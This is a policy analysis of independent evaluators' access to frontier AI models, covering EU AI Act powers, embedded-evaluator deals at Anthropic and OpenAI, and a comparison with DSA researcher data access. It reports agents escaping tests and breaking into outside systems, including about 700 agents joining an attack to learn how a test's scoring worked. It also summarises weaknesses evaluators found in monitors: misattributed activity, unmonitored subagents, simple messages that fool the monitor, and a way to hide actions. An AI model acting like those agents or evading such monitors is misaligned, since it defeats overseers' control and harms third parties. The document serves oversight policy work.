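Even a successful case might not restore their access. Article 93 lets the Commission require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but it does not mention Article 55, which requires developers to evaluate models for systemic risk. The Commission could fine a developer for breaching Article 55, and that threat might persuade the company to reopen access. But the company could admit other groups and still exclude the one that embarrassed it. That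 group would need the Commission to find that the company had retaliated. Even then, the company would have broken a voluntary code, which is not automatically a breach of the Act, although the Commission considers such commitments when it sets fines.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers their own route to data from large online platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent for models. The academics could still regain access indirectly in two ways. The Commission could appoint some of them as its experts, but they would then work for the Commission and have to keep what they learned confidential. Their earlier agreement with the developer could also count against their independence. Or the developer could offer to restore access during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can make such offers binding if they reduce a systemic risk, and outside testing arguably does.

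### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining those powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, gives 24 August.

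In one set of its first requests, the Commission asked about safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the separate rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but Article 91 obliges developers of general-purpose models to reply.

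On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

On 11 October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. That was over six weeks after the requests went out, so eight weeks for this step in the hypothetical case is realistic. The Commission did not name the companies, and a request does not imply that a company has broken the law. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced any fine or any evaluation of a model under Article 92. Its power to examine a model may deter developers from making careless claims,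 but there is no public example of its use.

### Staff, secrets and models kept out of Europe

The AI Office may have too few specialists to use its powers often, and any outside adjudicator would have the same problem. The Commission has the 60-member panel and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It can also appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research gained much of their experience by working with developers. The rule does not ban them, and the Commission would probably have to apply it flexibly to find enough qualified people.

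Developers have a serious security objection. Every outsider with access to a model's weights gives a thief one more target, and the Commission can have logs switched off that might be the only record of a theft. The regulation reduces this risk by limiting access to what suits the evaluation's purpose and by requiring experts to follow security protocols. The Commission could also work on the developer's machines. It has reason to want the logs off, because a developer that could see the tests could prepare for the next ones. But it should probably rarely have them switched off when it evaluates the most dangerous models.

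Confidentiality also limits what the public would learn. The Commission and its experts must protect business secrets. The Code requires developers to publish only summaries of their reports, and only when needed to assess or reduce the risk. An evaluation might therefore show that a danger finding was wrong without the excluded researchers seeing the evidence.

A developer can avoid most of these rules by not offering its model in the EU. The Commission's most drastic measure is to remove a model from the EU market, which is no threat to a developer that does not offer it there. The law firm CMS considered this problem in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. CMS had little doubt that Mythos Preview posed systemic risk in the Act's sense, but found it unclear whether the Act would cover a model blocked in Europe, even if someone used it to hack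 European systems. Anthropic could probably also have relied on an exemption for research and testing before release. CMS cited Politico reporting that the EU had largely been left out of discussions about the model, and ENISA later lost its invitation to Project Glasswing. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in September, it probably put that model beyond the Commission's reach too, whatever its reasons.

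## Embedded evaluators: access promised in advance and access given

Where the EU's rules do not apply, outsiders depend on whatever access the developer has promised, and until September 2026 the leading developers had promised very little. Anthropic wrote in its framework that external parties would help evaluate its models "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind used the same phrase. OpenAI promised to work with independent evaluators "when available and feasible". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research centre GovAI, collects these phrases. Because each developer decides what is appropriate or feasible, it can narrow outsiders' access at any time, for instance after a model is found to be dangerous, without breaking a promise.

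An access floor would remove that freedom by setting a minimum level of access in advance. The closest thing to one so far is a pledge to admit embedded evaluators, which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both made in September 2026. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

### What evaluators found from the inside

METR carried out the first trial of this kind at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line. Charnock and colleagues describe three weaknesses that METR found:

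- By changing one setting, the tester could make the system misidentify where an agent's activity came from, so the monitors were much less likely to check it.
- A bug left subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work, unmonitored.
- Simple messages could fool the monitor, and METR found them "extremely effective and robust".

METR called the flaw in the setting "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester who could only send queries to the model would have had almost no chance of finding it. But the trial was narrow, with one person examining part of one system, and METR's account did not cover whether Anthropic's staff followed up on the alerts that the monitors did raise.

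OpenAI admitted investigators after its models escaped from an internal test in July and broke into Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators could ask how OpenAI had compiled its records, and they requested fuller transcripts when the first set proved limited. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

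The investigators also had more material than they could read. METR's August report counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in six eight-hour days, three people would each have had to read about eight a minute. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". They still concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that a main motive was to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The report is more credible because they were open about their method, but its details are less certain than they would be after a longer visit.

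METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers did not verify this.

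OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise. The public got a broad summary in October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. All three exercises produced useful findings, but they were one-off arrangements that neither company was obliged to repeat.

### Accidents in outside tests

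Developers have a serious reason to control outside tests, because some of the summer's incidents happened during them. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that involved its partner Irregular. A misconfiguration gave the test machines live internet access when the models should have been isolated. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the tests also ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public models. Evaluators often need access without such safeguards, but a mistake in the test environment can then lead to a real attack.

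Anthropic halted all cyber evaluations on the day it found transcripts suggesting models might have reached the internet. It then planned tighter controls on outside testers' environments and broader monitoring of their transcripts and network traffic. OpenAI's milder August plan was to recommend security controls to Astra's outside testers.

It was reasonable to stop the tests until the company understood what had gone wrong. UK AISI had a similar incident in its own exercise in July, so the problem was not limited to one careless contractor. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test that OpenAI ran itself, and a misconfigured test at Meta let one of its models compromise another company's systems. These incidents are a good argument for stricter test environments, whoever runs the test, but a poor one for having fewer outside testers.

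Monitoring transcripts also lets the developer watch the testers work. The European Commission can require the developer to turn off the logs, but a private evaluator cannot.

Evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive either time. A developer can cite such incidents as a reason not to send a dangerous model to an evaluator's computers, but they are also a reason to let evaluators work on the developer's computers instead.

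### The September pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considered key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, though Nadella warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations.

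On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with no legal force. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet that pledge by having an outside auditor read documents for a week, so the accord seems to commit the companies to less than Amodei and Altman had already promised.

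The difference mattered because a company could keep the easier of the two promises and still claim to have kept its word. When OpenAI announced its first agreements two months later, it presented them as support for its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out.

### Anthropic's terms with Accenture and METR

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it a commercial interest in the industry it evaluates. ITPro's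 *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

METR got the deepest access. From October, six of its staff had Anthropic computers, office space, and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material, and model architecture.

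The architecture is the most debatable exception. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the team's material from other colleagues, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This makes a leak less likely and weakens the case for withholding the architecture.

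Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters story that NDTV ran as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

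METR is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is assigned to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has the weakest right to disagree in public of Anthropic's outside evaluators, although its task is the one most directly concerned with a dangerous ability. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

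The METR team may be too small for its task. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (Global Security Mag) that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The Hugging Face investigation supports his concern, though six people with no fixed departure date can cover far more than three people could in six days.

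### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. California sued the company at about the same time over what the state's Attorney General called a "loss of control" of its models. The four organisations have different tasks, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether the company's safeguards would detect it.
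- METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on an agreement about its scope.
- Transluce reviews the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

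The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of the two OpenAI evaluators whose conditions are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Models | Access on a par with Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected public and unreleased models, including versions saved during training | Selected public and unreleased models |
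| Staff contact | Staff may talk to METR as to a colleague | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can ask for others | Staff approved by OpenAI |
| Internal messages | Not among the listed exceptions | No access to Slack, the company's messaging tool | No access to Slack |
| Grounds for refusal | Customer data, legal privilege, model architecture | Technical infeasibility, security, intellectual property | Anything OpenAI has not approved in advance |
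| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed beforehand; METR may criticise redactions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Unclear |
| Publication | No veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Funding | METR's own | Unclear | Unclear |

Under Apollo's terms, its researchers can publish what OpenAI staff tell them in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo might verify this from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of unverified claims, which is fair, since an engineer may be mistaken. But if the only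 evidence is what staff remember, OpenAI can keep the substance out of the report.

METR's subject at OpenAI is narrow, but METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run and can test versions of the model from different stages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

Many researchers thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its researchers must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under that rule, such an employee is unlikely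 to bring Apollo a complaint about OpenAI's safety work.

Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each organisation and, in many cases, approve each member of an evaluator's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the magazine's description of the terms largely matches other accounts.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. They had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, and the stated reason for their firing was improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised employee-like access.

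The three have reason to resent the company, but they also saw how it dealt with outside investigators. Mowshowitz added that the firings could discourage the remaining staff from speaking openly to evaluators. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, because other employees may not know exactly what was allowed.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had made the same point about standards, and both companies are right. But Anthropic agreed to much broader terms with METR a month before OpenAI's announcement, also without any standards. The lack of standards may explain why the agreements differ, but not why OpenAI's fall short of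 what Altman promised.

Even some critics welcomed the agreements as a beginning. Mowshowitz considered all four organisations good choices, and Nathan Calvin of Encode called the collaborations a reasonable first step. Apollo's six-person team will probably learn things about OpenAI's models that no outsider could check before.

### Conditions for credible evaluation

In a GovAI paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees who assess similar risks or as senior alignment researchers. They say the developer should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluator that reason. Under OpenAI's terms with Transluce, by contrast, the evaluator starts with a list of approved material and has to argue for anything else.

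Under the proposal, evaluators would also work continuously and publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. A developer's monitoring and training change constantly, so a six-week review soon goes out of date. The developer could redact sensitive information under narrow rules, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Serious concerns that the developer failed to resolve would go to its board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government.

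To keep evaluators from taking what they overhear to a rival, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers supervise them on site, give them company computers, check any notes they take out of the building, and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. They argue that with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival the next day.

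Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the evaluator publishes. These clauses might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they would undermine the paper's other options, because a company with something to hide could withdraw just when the public most needed the report.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has also endorsed embedded assessments and set out the minimum conditions for them to be credible. In a public letter of 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, focused on the evaluators' independence. They wanted evaluators that frontier developers do not own or govern, that do no other significant business with those developers, and whose pay does not depend on their findings.

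METR appears to meet these conditions. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but the possibility of another such offer gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

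### A sample floor clause

None of these arrangements appears to specify what happens to an evaluator's access when a model crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic's exceptions for METR are defined by kind of information, so the company would struggle to use them to shut METR out after finding a model dangerous. OpenAI can refuse Apollo access because of "security risks", and it could easily present a threshold crossing as one. The agreements of 16 November focus on whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would detect it. They do not provide for an outsider to check whether OpenAI was right to declare Astra Critical.

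A clause that protected evaluators after a threshold crossing could read as follows:

1. If the developer decides that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or cannot rule this out, it may add security conditions to an evaluator's access. It may not use that decision to reduce the agreed depth of access, information or testing time.
2. If the developer refuses a request, it gives the evaluator written reasons within five working days. The reasons must name a specific risk and explain why no security condition would contain it.
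3. The evaluator may take a refusal, or a condition that makes the work impractical, to an outside adjudicator whom both sides chose in advance. The adjudicator rules within ten working days.
4. In an emergency the developer may suspend access immediately. The suspension ends after ten working days unless the adjudicator extends it.

Suppose a new model is so good at hacking that the developer will not let its weights leave one building. Under the clause, the developer can require evaluators to come to that building, use its computers and submit their notes for inspection. It does not have to give anyone a copy of the weights, but evaluators could still have white-box access on its machines. METR and Redwood worked under similar restrictions at OpenAI in the summer, when staff accompanied them and their OpenAI computers never left the premises. Such rules can make deep access easier to grant,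 because nobody has to send credentials over the internet, where a thief could steal them.

A university group that had tested earlier models remotely from another continent might not be able to afford to send three people abroad for two months. The developer would then have complied with the first part of the clause while still excluding a critic. The group could complain that the condition made its work impractical, and the adjudicator could order the developer to pay for travel or provide a secure room closer to the group.

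The emergency rule would have allowed Anthropic to halt cyber evaluations in July, when it needed to find out how its models had reached the internet. After ten working days, the company would have had to explain to the adjudicator why each evaluator should keep waiting. But no private clause could override a government order. A developer would probably hesitate to defy even an informal request, like the one that kept new models from UK AISI.

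A developer might distrust an evaluator who already has access because she has published two harsh papers about its models, one of which described a way around a filter before the company had fixed it. If the developer then declares that its next model has crossed the cyber threshold and wants to end her access, her harshness cannot justify doing so, because it is not a security risk. The early disclosure is a legitimate concern, but the developer could address it by requiring her to wait 30 days before publishing details of an attack.

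If the evaluator had passed confidential material to a rival, the adjudicator could uphold her exclusion. Her organisation should then be able to send someone else, so that the developer doesn't benefit from a vacancy. A developer may sometimes be right to distrust someone but unable to prove it, and a ruling that wrongly lets that person in could lead to a leak. Supervising evaluators and inspecting their notes reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

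### The critics whom nobody invited

The clause protects only people who already have an agreement, and developers choose those people. An outside body could assign some of the evaluator places, for instance by drawing lots among qualified applicants. A few such places would make it harder for a developer to have only friendly evaluators.

Developers could not safely offer places to everyone. If each evaluator had a hypothetical 1% chance of causing a serious leak in a year, and leaks were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 10% with ten evaluators and about 33% with forty. Developers can therefore promise a floor to only a limited number of people, and most critics will remain outside.

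Those critics have already found things that selected evaluators were not looking for. The Midas Project used only published documents for its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the researchers who protested against Fable 5's hidden limit had no special access either. Embedded evaluators can help such critics by publishing detailed evidence, but confidentiality agreements and the agreed scope of their work limit what they can share. None of the agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire would help a researcher who lost an account for probing the public product.

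## Social media platforms: when a regulator rules on researchers' access

Researchers who study social media have also relied on access that companies could take away. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In 2021 Facebook shut out some of its critics, saying it was protecting users, and a US regulator publicly contradicted that reason. The EU has since gone further by having regulators decide whether a platform's reasons for refusing access to its internal data are good enough.

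### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

In August 2021 Facebook banned the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, the New York University researchers who had created the Ad Observatory tool, according to The Hill's *FTC hits Facebook over ‘inaccurate’ explanation for banning researchers*. Edelson said the team had used its access to uncover flaws in Facebook's ad library and identify misinformation in political ads, the business writer Marcy Gordon reported. The team had also studied Facebook's apparent amplification of partisan misinformation. Facebook therefore had an interest in stopping the work.

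Facebook said it was protecting privacy. In 2019 it had agreed to pay a record $5 billion to settle allegations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had violated users' privacy. According to Verdict, Facebook claimed the researchers were scraping data, or collecting it automatically, in breach of terms it had introduced to comply with that settlement. After such a large penalty, Facebook had reason to be strict about who collected data from its site.

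Samuel Levine, acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, answered on 5 August in a public letter to Mark Zuckerberg, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021). He wrote that Facebook's explanation was inaccurate, as the company had by then acknowledged, because the settlement did not prevent it from "creating exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest". Levine complained that Facebook had cited the settlement without warning the FTC, and hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext.

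After the letter, Facebook could no longer claim that the settlement had forced it to exclude the researchers, and had to defend the ban as its own choice. Regulators rarely help critics of AI developers in this way. For example, when OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, no regulator could say what the text was meant to require, because none had negotiated it.

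The letter did not restore the researchers' accounts. Levine wrote that the FTC's role was not to resolve individual disputes between Facebook and third parties. He said the settlement allowed an exception for research but did not say it required one, so Facebook could still enforce its own terms. On the day of the letter, the researchers and their lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute were still asking the company to reinstate the accounts.

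### Who vets researchers in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, with extra duties for services that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Article 40 lets researchers request data from these very large services. Researchers apply to the company for data that is already public on its site, such as posts, and to a regulator for internal data, such as the results of tests on new features.

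Before the Act, researchers depended on the platforms' voluntary initiatives, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Each EU country has since appointed an independent authority, called a Digital Services Coordinator, to assess researchers' applications for data access. Researchers can apply through the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the platform's country makes the decision. Coimisiún na Meán is Ireland's coordinator, and it handles most cases because most of the largest platforms have their EU base there.

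The text of Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires applicants to show that they:

- belong to a research organisation, such as a university;
- are independent of commercial interests;
- have disclosed who funds the research;
- can keep the data secure and confidential;
- need the data they are asking for, for the period they have requested;
- will use it to study systemic risks in the EU, or the measures platforms take against them;
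- will publish their results free of charge.

None of these conditions depends on what the platform thinks of the researcher. If a coordinator finds that an applicant meets the conditions, it must grant the applicant "vetted researcher" status for that project and send the platform a binding "reasoned request". The request sets the start and end dates for access and the terms for using the data.

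### How a platform can object

A platform has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change the request. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case, it must propose an alternative that would still serve the purpose of the research. For instance, it could offer to let researchers analyse the data on its own computers instead of sending them copies.

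The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. When a platform objects on security grounds, the coordinator must consider whether the platform has substantiated the weakness, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions in the request already reduce the risk. The coordinator can consult experts with no ties to either side. According to the preamble, commercial considerations should not automatically lead to a refusal, but may justify stricter conditions.

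A platform that disagrees with the decision can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator may decline, and its original decision stands if mediation fails. Either side can go to court.

| Stage | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Coordinator assesses the application | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Platform asks for changes | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
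| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Up to 40 working days |

If every stage takes the full time allowed, with no extension or court case, the process lasts about 33 weeks. That is slightly longer than the 30 weeks between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra.

Article 40 also protects researchers after they get access. If a platform thinks a vetted researcher has broken the conditions, it can tell the coordinator, which investigates and decides whether to end the access. The coordinator must let the researcher respond before ending access. An AI evaluator whose access ends after a danger finding has no such right under any of the arrangements developers announced in 2026.

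### No approvals in the first ten months

The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. According to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026), a Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained access.

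The coordinators had still not approved an application by mid-September. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, who described the coordinators as a major gatekeeper. They review applications closely and ask researchers several rounds of questions before considering approval. Researchers who want to compare several platforms must apply separately for each.

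Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one rejection in *If at first you don’t succeed*. Their team wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines. They applied on the day the EU's application website opened. After about 80 working days, the Irish regulator found that they had failed five of the seven conditions. It did not accept their proof that they worked at universities because the documents were not in one of its official languages.

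Goanta and Iamnitchi blame much of this on their own preparation. They had treated the application like one for a research grant, when it was a legal procedure for which they needed help from their universities' lawyers and security staff. They add that coordinators have limited resources and that weak applications lengthen the queue for everyone.

A platform can object only after a coordinator has issued a request. In June the law firm Matheson noted in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* that the Irish regulator had not issued any. Article 40 offers AI regulators a carefully designed procedure, but with no approvals by September either, no coordinator had yet carried out its most relevant part, which is weighing a platform's security objection against a researcher's needs.

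### X judges its own applicants

The rules on public data have been in use longer, and they let the company decide first whether to grant access. The European Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

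The Commission's reasons show how a company can turn a reasonable condition into a barrier. *Digital Services Act* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that X rejected applicants who could not prove beyond doubt that the data would serve only research on systemic risks. The Commission considered this reading of the condition too narrow, and decided that taking more than two months over an application was an undue delay. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that the access X offered researchers was equivalent to a package it sold to anyone for $5,000 a month. X would therefore have struggled to argue that the data was too sensitive to share.

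The Commission also decided that platforms cannot use their terms to ban all scraping of public data. Researchers who meet the conditions do not need the platform's permission. The decision would have weakened Facebook's 2021 argument, but only for public data and research on risks in the EU.

Researchers can also enforce the rule themselves. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group, access to public data until the end of June so it could study risks around Hungary's elections. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue. Alvarado Rincón and her co-authors consider the ruling important because it recognised an individual right to the data and let researchers sue in their own country.

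In July the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X promised free access, faster decisions and terms that let eligible researchers scrape public data. It has six months to carry out the plan before an outside audit. The Board for Digital Services, which helps coordinate oversight of the Act, had called the overall plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, warned that X might have made its promises only to avoid daily penalties, and that researchers would have to apply again to find out.

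X had accepted few researchers, but by September the coordinators had approved none. The coordinators were handling more sensitive data under new rules and were still considering many applications, so the comparison is unfair to them. But a critic who waits a year for an impartial decision may miss the event she wanted to study, just as if a hostile company had refused her.

### From platform data to dangerous models

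Article 40 already applies to one AI service, ChatGPT. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added it to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. Researchers can therefore apply for internal data about ChatGPT, perhaps including records of how OpenAI changed its filters. But Article 40 gives them a right to data, not to run a model with its safeguards off. Only regulators can require a company to explain how its service's algorithms work and how it tested them.

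Extending the right to dangerous models would be harder to justify. A leak of platform data can expose users' private lives or a company's secrets, but a stolen model that can break into computer networks could harm people who have never used the developer's products. Unlike a data set, a model can also act on its own. During security tests in 2026, models attacked real systems without anyone telling them to.

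The same questions about likelihood, severity and precautions can lead to opposite answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a study is worth €1 million to the public, and a secure room reduces the chance of a serious leak from 2% to 0.1%. If a leak of platform data would do €10 million of damage, the expected cost is €10,000, and the regulator should allow the study. If a leak of the model would do €10 billion of damage, the expected cost is €10 million, and the regulator should refuse or insist on precautions that bring the chance below 0.01%.

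Article 40 lets platforms object to giving researchers access when it would put the platforms' own security or secrets at risk. A rule for AI models would also need to let developers object when access would seriously endanger the public. The developer should still have to give evidence of the danger and propose another way to do the research, such as testing in the developer's own building or using a version of the model with only some safeguards removed.

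**Secure environments.** A coordinator can already require researchers to work in a secure environment that identifies each user, logs access and prevents copying. The environment must also provide enough computing power for the study. An environment for testing a dangerous model would have to contain the model as well as the data, along with simulated targets for the model to attack, and have no connection to the internet. Article 40's rules allow a third party to run the environment. This could settle the argument over logs, because the third party could keep the records needed to investigate a theft without letting the developer watch the tests.

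Coordinators check researchers' independence and their plans for protecting data. For a dangerous model, the regulator would probably also need to check each person's background, since a tester can remember an attack method without taking any files. Starting these checks only after a model crosses a threshold would waste months, so the regulator could clear a pool of researchers in advance and then decide only whether each project was suitable. It would also have to let researchers delay or withhold details of attacks, despite a general duty to publish.

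Fifteen days is a short time to judge whether a model could escape from a test room or whether a weaker version would be enough for the research. Ireland's media regulator would need a different kind of staff to do this. The EU's AI Office would be a better choice because it already has the power to examine models. It would still need outside advisers, but Article 40's rules bar experts with financial ties to either side from advising on the case. The AI Office might have to train its own specialists before it could apply that rule to every application.
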